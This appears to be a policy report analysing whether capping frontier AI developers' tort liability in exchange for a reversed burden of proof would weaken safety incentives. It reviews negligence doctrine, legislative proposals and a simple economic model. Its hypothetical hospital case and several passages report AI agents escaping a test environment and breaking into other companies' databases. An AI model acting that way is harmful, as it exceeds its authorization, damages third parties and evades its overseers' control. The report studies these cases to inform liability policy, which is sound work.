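# Capping Frontier AI Developers' Liability in Exchange for a Reversed Burden of Proof: Effects on Safety Incentives

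## How a liability cap and a reversed burden of proof work

A liability cap is a legal maximum on what a defendant must pay for harm. Lawmakers have sometimes given a whole industry a cap in exchange for a reversed burden of proof, which means that injured people no longer have to prove the company was at fault. The Warsaw Convention of 1929, a treaty on international flights, is the classic example. It limited what an airline owed each passenger and required the airline to prove that it had taken care. Legislators could offer the same bargain to frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether those companies would then take less care depends on what a victim has to prove in court today, and on what the cap and the reversed burden would each change.

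### A lawsuit over a damaged hospital

Suppose a billing firm rents an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself, to chase unpaid invoices, including one owed by a hospital. The agent reaches a login page it has no password for, gets past it through a flaw in the hospital's software, and wipes the database of medication orders. Nurses work from paper for two days. Twenty patients receive wrong doses and suffer $2 million of harm each, and the hospital spends $30 million rebuilding its systems, for a total loss of $70 million. This is third-party harm because neither the hospital nor the patients have a contract with the agent's developer.

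The story is plausible. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into another company's online database.

The hospital and the patients sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm. Unless a special rule applies, they must sue for negligence, which makes the developer liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and damages.

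Duty concerns whether the developer owed these people any care, and usually it did. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whose person or property it foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract. But the duty has limits, and defendants dispute how far it extends. OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing among other things that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The duty also covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan gives an example close to the hospital's, in which a model repeatedly enters someone's online database and deletes nothing, but leaves the owner with a large bill for investigating what happened.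 The owner can't recover that money under current tort law. If the agent had only looked through the hospital's records, the hospital might well be in the same position.

Breach means that the developer fell short of reasonable care. According to the AI policy group Fathom, courts weigh how likely the harm was, how severe it was, and how burdensome further precautions would have been. The hospital might argue that the developer should have tested whether the agent would break into systems, or added a monitor to stop it at a locked login page. Courts treat a departure from industry practice as strong evidence of negligence.

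To prove causation, the hospital must show that this agent did the damage and that the damage would not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the developer skipped a week of testing, for example, the hospital must persuade the jury that the missing week would have exposed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the agent back.

Damages are the money that makes good the loss, here $70 million. A jury can add punitive damages if the developer acted recklessly.

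Duty is mostly a question for the judge. On the rest, the plaintiff carries the burden of proof: the duty to convince the court of a fact, with the risk of losing if one does not. The standard is "more likely than not", so if jurors think it exactly as likely as not that the developer was careless, the developer wins. Lawyers split the burden in two. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for the judge to let a jury decide, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to win the jury over. (The distinction sounds pedantic, but some reforms shift only the burden of production.)

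### Who holds the evidence

To show breach, the hospital needs to know how the developer trained the model, what the tests before release found, who read the results, and what the logs recorded of the agent's session. The developer has nearly all of this information, while the hospital has a wiped database and perhaps some network records. Even specialists have this problem. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the opacity of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to check whether companies' claims about their own safety are true.

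Plaintiffs can force a defendant to hand over documents before trial, a process called discovery. Ramakrishnan expects victims of egregious model behavior to find enough evidence this way to reach a jury. He worries more that discovery is expensive and slow, which lowers the settlement a victim can expect and deters some victims from suing at all. Few people can explain the documents to a jury, and many of the independent testers who could are former employees of the AI companies, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to the models.

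Some of the evidence may not exist. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download, it would have no log of what users did with them. Developers also have a reason not to test too thoroughly, because an internal test showing that the agent tended to break through login pages would be the hospital's strongest evidence and could expose the developer to punitive damages for having known.

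The opacity of the model probably matters less than its reputation suggests. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, say the "black-box" problem has defeated some scholars altogether. Ramakrishnan replies that courts judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and that nobody has to explain a careless driver's brain to a jury. This argument seems right for breach, but it helps less with the second link of causation, where the hospital has to say what the model would have done after different testing.

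None of this is unique to AI. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court observed that an injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. His argument helped create modern product liability law.

### Moving the burden

The mildest relief would ease only the hospital's burden of production. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may, but need not, infer carelessness from the accident alone. Ramakrishnan would extend this doctrine to AI. A plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, would reach the jury without further proof of breach. Breaking into a hospital's database should count as such a malfunction.

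A presumption of fault goes further, because the court assumes fault unless the defendant disproves it. The hospital must still prove that the agent did the damage and what the damage cost. The developer must then produce its records and convince the jury that its testing and safeguards were reasonable. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the developer now loses, and it may also lose if its records have gaps. A developer with good records of careful work still wins, as it would under ordinary negligence. The rule changes the outcome when the evidence is unclear, and the difficulties of evidence described above suggest that this would happen often.

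Under a presumption of causation, a hospital suing an AI developer must still prove carelessness, but the court assumes that the developer's product caused the harm. The developer must then point to another cause, such as a human intruder who got in on the same night. A wider version also presumes that the carelessness caused the harm, so a developer that skipped a week of testing must show that the week would have made no difference. American judges occasionally do something similar. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), California's supreme court shifted the burden on causation to the defendant, citing the parties' relative culpability and the difficulty the plaintiffs faced.

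Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* uses the standard examples of a person who blasts with dynamite and a neighbor who keeps a tiger. People often confuse strict liability with a presumption of fault, which lets a developer avoid liability by proving that it took every reasonable precaution. Even under strict liability, the hospital must prove that this agent caused the loss.

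### The present rule in the United States

Negligence, which the plaintiff must prove, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Ramakrishnan and Weil agree on this but disagree about how much negligence covers. Weil thinks courts inquire narrowly, asking whether a driver was speeding but never whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. By the same logic, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

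Ramakrishnan thinks a jury can find that releasing a dangerous model was itself careless, much as a court has held that selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use breaches the duty of care. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. In each case, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions. But these are early cases, and the defenses developers choose are weak evidence of what juries will accept.

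Strict liability could arrive by two routes. One is the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, which covers using dynamite and keeping a tiger. Judges are slow to add activities to that list, and they generally don't apply the rule to makers of dangerous products once those products have left their control. A legislature could declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, as a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do.

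The other route is product liability, parts of which are strict. It applies only if software counts as a product, which courts have not settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, and the parties later settled. A California court had held in 2023 that social media platforms were not. Plaintiffs hedge by pleading both product liability and negligence, as in three new San Francisco suits that Gibson (2026) reports in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*. Even if software counts as a product, product liability covers only things that a company sells or distributes, so the hospital would have to rely on negligence if the agent had escaped from the developer's own laboratory. Some product claims also depend on whether a design's risks outweighed its benefits, which is close to asking whether the developer took reasonable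 care.

This may change soon. In the autumn of 2026, senators of both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, Law360 reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Limiting the sum

A cap limits how much the developer pays but doesn't change what has to be proved. The table applies some invented caps to the hospital accident and to a worse one in which the same flaw hits ten such hospitals in one night. Both cases assume that the developer loses in court.

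| Rule | One hospital (loss $70 million) | Ten hospitals (loss $700 million) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $70 million | $700 million |
| $500,000 per victim | $10.5 million | $105 million |
| $25 million per accident | $25 million | $25 million, or $250 million if each hospital counts as an accident |
| $100 million in total | $70 million | $100 million |
| Immunity | nothing | nothing |

Under the cap per victim, the developer's bill still grows with the number of victims, but those who lose most recover the smallest share of their losses. The hospital recovers $500,000 of its $30 million. The effect of the cap per accident depends on what counts as one accident, which is hard to settle when thousands of copies of a model share a defect. If the harm to the ten hospitals counts as one accident, the victims recover less than 4% of their losses, and the developer would owe nothing more for harm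 to an eleventh hospital. A total cap limits everything a company owes, for example for one year or one model, so later victims get nothing once earlier claims have used it up.

Immunity, also called a safe harbor, bars certain claims altogether, often only if the defendant met some standard. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes versions for AI in which developers qualify through outside audits and disclosure.

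Many caps have a cap breaker, which is conduct, such as gross negligence, that removes the limit. If the victim has to prove that conduct, they again face the evidence problem that reversing the burden of proof was meant to solve. Every company also has an informal cap, since it cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it could not pay the full damages it might owe.

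### The bargain and the open question

The bargain combines a cap on the developer's liability with a shift in the burden of proof from victim to defendant. (Some versions use strict liability instead of the shifted burden.) Its defenders give two aims. The first is to protect a young industry from ruinous claims. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that innovative technologies very often have limited exposure to lawsuits, and cites the COVID vaccine and SpaceX's rocket launches. The second is to pay victims faster, without years of argument over fault. Weil finds both aims in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear plants and makes it easier for victims to recover damages. He rejects that model for AI because he thinks it makes sense only if the main job of liability is to compensate people rather than to prevent catastrophes.

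His objection concerns the cap, which lowers what a developer can expect to pay, but the reversed burden of proof raises it. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that a careless developer loses 30% of suits like the hospital's when the victim must prove fault, and 80% when the developer must disprove it. Without the bargain, the developer can expect to pay 30% of $70 million, or $21 million. With the bargain and a cap of $25 million per accident, it can expect to pay 80% of $25 million, or $20 million, almost the same. For an accident a tenth of the size, the expected payment rises from $2.1 million to $5.6 million. For the ten hospitals, counted as one accident, it falls from $210 million to $20 million.

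Those figures are what a careless company pays. The safety incentive is instead the amount a company expects to save in liability by spending more on preventing harm. A careful company would also lose some cases if it had to prove its care, and the more often that happened, the less its care would save it. The bargain's net effect is therefore not obvious, and depends on how often victims of real carelessness now lose for lack of proof, how reliably a careful company could prove its care, and how much of the expected harm would come from accidents with damages above the cap.

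## What has been proposed for frontier AI

Almost no one has proposed capping frontier AI developers' liability in exchange for a reversed burden of proof. Two proposals pair a liability cap with a rule that spares victims from proving fault. One is a resolution the European Parliament adopted in October 2020, which asked the European Commission for a law on AI liability. The other is in Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which uses American nuclear power as its model.

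Most other proposals contain only half of the bargain, either protecting developers or helping victims. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers without changing the victim's burden of proof, as would a plan by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, to shield developers that earn a private safety certificate. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive eases the victim's burden without capping damages. The ARCH Act, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, and the CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, also aim to help victims. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the standard but make it easier to prove.

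| Proposal | Standard of liability | Who proves what | Cap | Insurance duty | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution | Strict, for high-risk AI systems | Victim proves harm and causation | €2 million for death and injury, €1 million for property and some economic loss | Yes | Not binding; never became law |
| Trout | Strict, for catastrophic events | Victim proves harm and causation | Around $200 billion | Yes | Scholarly proposal, 2024 |
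| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for very large harms, unless intentional or reckless | No rule on the burden | Developer owes nothing if it qualifies | No | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 22, 2026 |
| Ball's certification plan | Immunity for customers' misuse | Burden unchanged | Certified developer owes nothing for misuse | No | Policy proposal, 2025 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict, for defective products | Victim proves defect and causation, but courts presume them in some cases | None | No | Applies to products sold after December 9, 2026 |
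| ARCH Act | Strict, for catastrophic harm | Victim proves harm and causation | None | No | Model bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developer liability for harm by AI agents | Easier suits for third parties | None announced | None announced | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |
| Ramakrishnan | Negligence | After a clear malfunction, victim reaches the jury without other proof of carelessness; in a stronger version, developer must prove its care | None | No | Scholarly proposal, 2026 |

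### A cap with strict liability

Trout's plan applies only to what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by a monetary threshold, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable for these events and would be the only party victims could sue. If the hospital accident counted as one, the hospital would have no claim against the billing firm that rented the agent. Trout puts the liability on developers because he thinks they can prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, especially as models act with less human direction.

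He supports a cap mainly because he expects insurance premiums for unlimited cover to be prohibitive. Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is or what it would cost, and insurers charge extra for that uncertainty. A cap and a single defendant both limit what insurers could lose. He also thinks premiums should be kept affordable because frontier AI benefits many people who never pay for it.

One objection to a cap is that developers will take less care. Trout replies that insolvency already limits what any company pays. If lawmakers set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure up to it, developers will have more at stake than they do now. That seems right for a startup. But Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars, so a $200 billion cap would remove liability that Alphabet now faces.

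The $200 billion figure comes from another argument. Trout expects that a cap much above that sum would make developers do less without making them more careful. He offers no model or data for the number. Even if he is right, doing less can be a precaution, because a developer that cannot make an agent safe can still delay its release. If larger potential damages would cause that delay, the cap removes a safety incentive. So this argument should persuade only people who think slower development is mostly a drawback.

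The plan relies heavily on compulsory insurance. A judgment-proof company has little reason to fear damages beyond its means, but it has to pay its premium every year. Trout also argues that the companies leading the race are probably those that most underestimate the danger, a form of what economists call the winner's curse. A premium makes them pay for the risk they underestimate. He expects insurers to act somewhat like regulators, because with few past accidents to help them set prices, they would have to inspect developers and study how failures happen. They would also have to pool their money to cover losses this large, so none of them would need to worry that a competitor was profiting from its safety research. Trout concedes that insurers cannot fully replace regulation, and he envisions government cover for losses that no insurer could bear.

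Weil rejects the nuclear model and proposes another way to make developers pay in advance for catastrophes they could never afford. Courts would award punitive damages when an accident of ordinary size nearly became a catastrophe. This requires neither a liability cap nor an insurer willing to cover the worst case, but it works only if smaller accidents happen first and juries can judge how close they came to catastrophe.

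The European Parliament's resolution covered all high-risk AI systems, not only frontier models. It made operators strictly liable and required them to carry insurance. The term "operator" was broad enough to include a company that keeps supporting a system after selling access to it. All the victims of one operation of a system had to share the €2 million for death and injury and the €1 million for property. In the hospital accident, twenty patients with $40 million of harm would share €2 million, and the hospital would receive at most €1 million for its $30 million loss. Together they would recover about 5% of their losses, unless they could win more under ordinary product liability law, which the resolution left unchanged.

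Trout's cap is about 100,000 times larger than the Parliament's, and an accident of this size would not reach it. A developer under his plan would keep its full incentive to prevent the accident, while an operator under the Parliament's plan would stop paying more for injuries after the second patient. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive with a presumption of causation instead of the caps, and in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

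Ramakrishnan cites a 2019 proposal by Jin Yoshikawa to replace most tort claims with social insurance that would pay people injured by AI without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. Developers would no longer face damages, so any safety incentive would have to come from how the government funded the insurance.

### Protection without easier proof

Under the Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a frontier developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" unless it caused that harm intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an act that the model carried out with no meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a human did it. To qualify, the developer would have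 to publish a safety protocol, follow it up to the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results. Cutinello, a reporter for the Illinois political news service The Daily Line, calls the bill an initiative of OpenAI.

Under these thresholds, a developer could owe less for a larger accident. After the accident at one hospital, which injured twenty patients, the developer would face an ordinary negligence suit for $70 million. If the same flaw seriously injured 200 patients across ten hospitals, the accident would pass the threshold of 100 and count as a critical harm, and a qualifying developer that had been merely careless would owe nothing.

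The conditions are also easy to meet. The protocol need contain only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, all of which the developer chooses itself. The protocol must say whether the developer will use outside assessors, but the developer need not use any. The developer could skip both documents for a model that it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer can also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models, which would probably mean more outside scrutiny.

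*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting the technology reach people and businesses. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state government relations for Anthropic, called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the protection, because developers could still be liable if they were reckless or if the accident was smaller. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children.

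Weil told Munis that the bill gave "near total protection" and demanded very little in exchange. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring intent or recklessness sets a very low bar. Her comparison assumes that frontier AI belongs in the same legal category as dynamite, and courts have not yet accepted that. But recklessness is a low bar even compared with negligence, the standard that nearly every other company has to meet. Illinois voters also seem to have been unsympathetic. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cites a poll in which 90% of respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question was about exemption in general, so the figure probably overstates opposition to a conditional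 shield.

The bill never came to a vote. The state senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. It was still there in mid-June, according to the Illinois General Assembly's legislative record for *SB3444* (2026).

SB 3444 would take claims away from victims and give them nothing in return, so it is not the exchange this report examines. The bill does not specify who must prove recklessness. If victims had to, they would need even better evidence from inside the company than they now need to prove carelessness. The public would get some documents, which the developer could redact to protect trade secrets.

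Ball's plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would demand more of developers. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify companies that chose to take part. Certified companies would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal had told the agent to break into the hospital, the hospital could not sue a certified developer. Nobody gave that instruction in the accident described, so the safe harbor probably wouldn't apply and the hospital would still have to prove negligence. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes California's SB 813, which offered similar protection to developers that comply with third-party standards.

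Under schemes like these, a company's incentive is to satisfy the certifier. This might work better than lawsuits if the certifier sees internal test results and sets demanding standards, but it would work worse if certifiers competed for customers by being lenient. Ball's plan leaves the victim's burden of proof unchanged for any claim that survives, so it does not exchange a liability cap for a reversed burden of proof either. In 2016, Matthew Scherer proposed a stricter exchange, which Ramakrishnan cites. Under his plan, AI that no agency had certified as safe would ordinarily be subject to strict liability, so a developer that avoided certification would be worse off than it is today.

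Ball has also drafted a bill that relies on ordinary tort law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would require transparency from frontier developers, "clarify and reinforce the common law", and create a three-year national learning period meant to prevent a patchwork of AI regulations.

### Easier proof without a cap

The law professor Ryan Calo argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to make AI developers strictly liable, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Legislators would have to impose strict liability, as they largely have in Europe.

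The EU's Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive lightens this burden. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it. A patient harmed by the hospital agent could probably use all of these rules.

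The 1985 directive, which this one replaces, let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could not be lower than 70 million ECU (the euro's predecessor), and Germany set its own at €85 million. The new directive drops this option. If a defective agent caused $400 million of harm to patients at ten hospitals, the developer would face liability for the full amount. The hospitals would recover nothing, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used only for work. A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defense could matter a great deal for models whose behavior their developers struggle to predict.

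Under the Future of Life Institute's proposed *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, victims would have to prove that a frontier model caused a catastrophe, but not that the model was defective. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly or autonomously. (California already bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously, under a bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in *AB 316* in 2025.) A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries from all of one developer's models over twelve months count together, so many small accidents could add up to a catastrophe. The case of ten hospitals with 200 injured patients would qualify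 only as a disruption of critical infrastructure, and the single-hospital case probably would not qualify.

The Institute argues for strict liability on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk and that a handful of companies create it and profit from it. The bill's findings also cite contracts in which developers pass their liability on to customers who have little ability to test the models. The ARCH Act would void those clauses and exempt the customers from its strict liability.

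The bill's weak point is the company that cannot pay. Its findings describe harm too large for any victim or customer to insure against, yet it does not require developers to insure. It deals with insolvency only through joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies and leaves that company to recover the others' shares. If a developer built an agent on another company's downloadable model, caused a catastrophe and went bankrupt, the company that released the original model would owe the unpaid part as well. This gives developers a reason to care who builds on their work, and the bill extends their liability for released weights to foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. But joint and several liability covers only developers with very large training runs that contributed to the model. Often there will be just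 one such developer, and nobody else would pay its unpaid damages. The Price-Anderson Act spreads the cost further by making every reactor owner contribute after any owner's serious accident.

For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and list the factors that make a model defective, including its mechanisms for human control. Developers, distributors and the companies that deploy the model could be jointly liable, according to the institute's summary. Victims could gain less than it seems, because the leading guidance for American judges has treated design defects much like negligence since 1998, as Ball points out in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A hospital that sued over an agent's design would need much the same evidence as before, unless the statutory factors made the defect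 easy to show.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* of 2025, a similar bill, would let people sue developers in federal court. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, lists the grounds for suing as defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous defect at the time of deployment. The bill also has a title against "unconscionable liability limitations", so it would work against liability caps that companies write for themselves.

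Incidents with AI agents led to two more bills in the autumn of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced one that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Less than a week later, Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties, such as the hospital, to sue developers. Reversing the burden of proof is one way to do that, but lawmakers could also establish that developers owe third parties a duty of care, or let third parties recover purely financial losses.

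The AI Frontiers article describes another way to ease proof. Some wrongs, such as fraud, require intent, and a victim would find it hard to prove what a model intended. Under the proposed rule, the court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the law requires. This would help the hospital if it sued over the break-in as an intentional wrong, but it would not help the hospital show that the developer's testing was careless.

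### Keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks the stricter rules would fit frontier AI badly. Product liability would not cover models that a company uses only internally, stolen models, or many of the models that companies give away. Strict liability for dangerous activities would make a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while much of the benefit goes to people who pay the developer nothing. Developers might then withhold useful capabilities, including ones that help people defend themselves. Negligence covers all of these situations and lets a jury weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

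He would change negligence in two ways. First, courts would recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do things the law forbids humans to do, even where the only damage is financial or emotional. The hospital could then recover the cost of investigating a break-in that destroyed nothing. Second, courts would apply his rule for clear malfunctions. A stronger version of that rule would presume fault, reversing the burden of proof as the bargain does, but without a cap and only for accidents in which the model plainly misbehaved.

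Ramakrishnan doubts that any liability rule is enough. He argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from testing thoroughly, so government or independent experts must check their work before accidents happen. This disincentive is a problem for every uncapped proposal. Strict liability weakens it, since victims don't need a developer's test results to prove fault, but the results could still help prove causation or support punitive damages.

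Two Senate drafts would create a federal duty of care for AI companies. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes one of them, the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, as a step toward product liability that would override some state AI rules but still let states offer stronger protections. The other would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether such a law helped victims would depend partly on the state rules it replaced.

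### The companies and the White House

In June 2026, eleven days after the Illinois bill stalled, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal law. It recommends yearly outside audits, incident reports and penalties for companies that break the rules. It also states that liability frameworks "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". This may not be a reversal of the company's support for SB 3444. That bill has conditions and excludes reckless developers, so OpenAI could maintain that its safe harbor was never a blanket one. The blueprint also recommends that federal law replace state laws on the same frontier risks, but it does not specify what should happen to state liability claims.

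Three months later, on September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable." He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which called for a slowdown and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations between companies. The Associated Press described this as an antitrust waiver, which would not have reduced Anthropic's liability to anyone its models injured. Bessent may also have had OpenAI's position in Illinois in mind, but his testimony doesn't make that clear.

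Bessent repeated the refusal on CNBC the following week. He attributed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face to OpenAI's management, and said that the labs could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The simplest case against a cap is his argument that a company will prevent harm if it has to pay for it. He did not explain how this would work for the extinction-level event he mentioned in the same interview, which would leave no one to bring a lawsuit and no company to pay damages.

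The administration has so far supported liability only under existing law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, and that few precedents settle how careful developers must be or how responsibility is divided between developer and user. Hawley wants new legislation, which put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party at a hearing on September 30, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Also in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

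## What economic theory predicts

Since the 1970s, economists have modeled a company as comparing the cost of each precaution with the damages that the precaution would save. In this model, capping a developer's liability in exchange for reversing the burden of proof can make the developer more or less careful, and modest changes in the assumptions reverse the result. The model leaves out companies' concerns about their reputation and their regulators.

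### Care, harm and damages

Suppose a developer spends x on care before it releases a model. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If an accident causes harm H, the total cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H. The best level of care minimizes this total.

Under ideal conditions, strict liability and negligence both lead the company to spend the amount on safety that minimizes society's total cost. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits Brown with proving this in 1973. Under strict liability the company pays for all the harm, so its total cost equals society's and it chooses the amount that minimizes both. Under negligence it pays for harm only if it spent less than that amount. Spending that amount costs the company less than underspending and paying for the harm,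 and spending more would gain it nothing.

The proof assumes that a careless company always loses in court and always pays in full. The bargain changes how often it loses and how much it pays, so the model needs more quantities. Let q be the chance that the victim wins, C the cap, and W the company's assets. After losing, the company pays the smallest of H, C and W, written min(H, C, W). Before any accident, it can therefore expect to pay:

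p(x) × q × the average of min(H, C, W)

The safety incentive is this figure for a careless company minus the same figure for a careful one. A careful company has fewer accidents, and if liability depends on fault, it should also lose a smaller share of the lawsuits that follow.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for using the same terms for defendants who escape liability and defendants who cannot pay. The distinction matters here because reversing the burden of proof lets fewer careless developers escape liability, while the cap reduces what the others pay.

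### A $10 billion accident

In this invented example, spending $40 million on care cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The spending is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 million of harm on average. The company has enough money to pay the full $10 billion. Victims win 15% of suits against a careless company when they must prove fault, and 90% when the company must disprove it. A careful company always avoids liability under either rule, an important assumption relaxed over the next few pages.

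| Rule | Careless company expects to pay | Careful company expects to pay | Saving from care | Does it spend the $40 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim proves fault, no cap | $30 million | nothing | $30 million | No |
| Victim proves fault, $3 billion cap | $9 million | nothing | $9 million | No |
| Presumed fault, no cap | $180 million | nothing | $180 million | Yes |
| Presumed fault, $3 billion cap | $54 million | nothing | $54 million | Yes |
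| Strict liability, no cap | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, $3 billion cap | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million | No |

Under the ordinary rule, with no cap, the company skips the precaution because carelessness costs it only $30 million. Capping liability and presuming fault together raise that cost to $54 million, so the company takes the precaution. The cap cuts the payment by a factor of 3.3, but the reversed burden of proof makes a careless company lose six times as often.

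In every pair of rows, though, the cap reduces how much the company saves by taking care. The best argument for a cap therefore has to rest on something other than the incentive to take care, for example that legislators would never shift the burden of proof without it, or that no insurer would cover the company otherwise. A reader who thinks a reversed burden could pass by itself should prefer it without the cap, at least on safety grounds.

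The result also depends on how often victims win today. If they already won 27% of their suits against careless companies, the ordinary rule would cost a careless company $54 million, the same as the bargain. If they won more often, the bargain would weaken the incentive to take care. A lower cap also weakens that incentive. With presumed fault, the company stops taking care once the cap falls below about $2.2 billion, and below about $1.7 billion its incentive is weaker than under the ordinary rule.

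### Why a fault rule withstands a cap

In the table, only presumed fault makes the company careful when the cap is $3 billion, even though a careless company expects to pay slightly more under strict liability ($60 million instead of $54 million).

This is because taking care saves a company more under a fault rule than under strict liability. Under a fault rule, a company that takes care pays nothing, so it saves the whole expected payment. Under strict liability, it still pays for the accidents that happen anyway, so it saves only the payments for the accidents it prevents. In the example, care prevents half of the accidents, so strict liability needs a cap above $4 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, while a fault rule with perfect proof needs only $2 billion.

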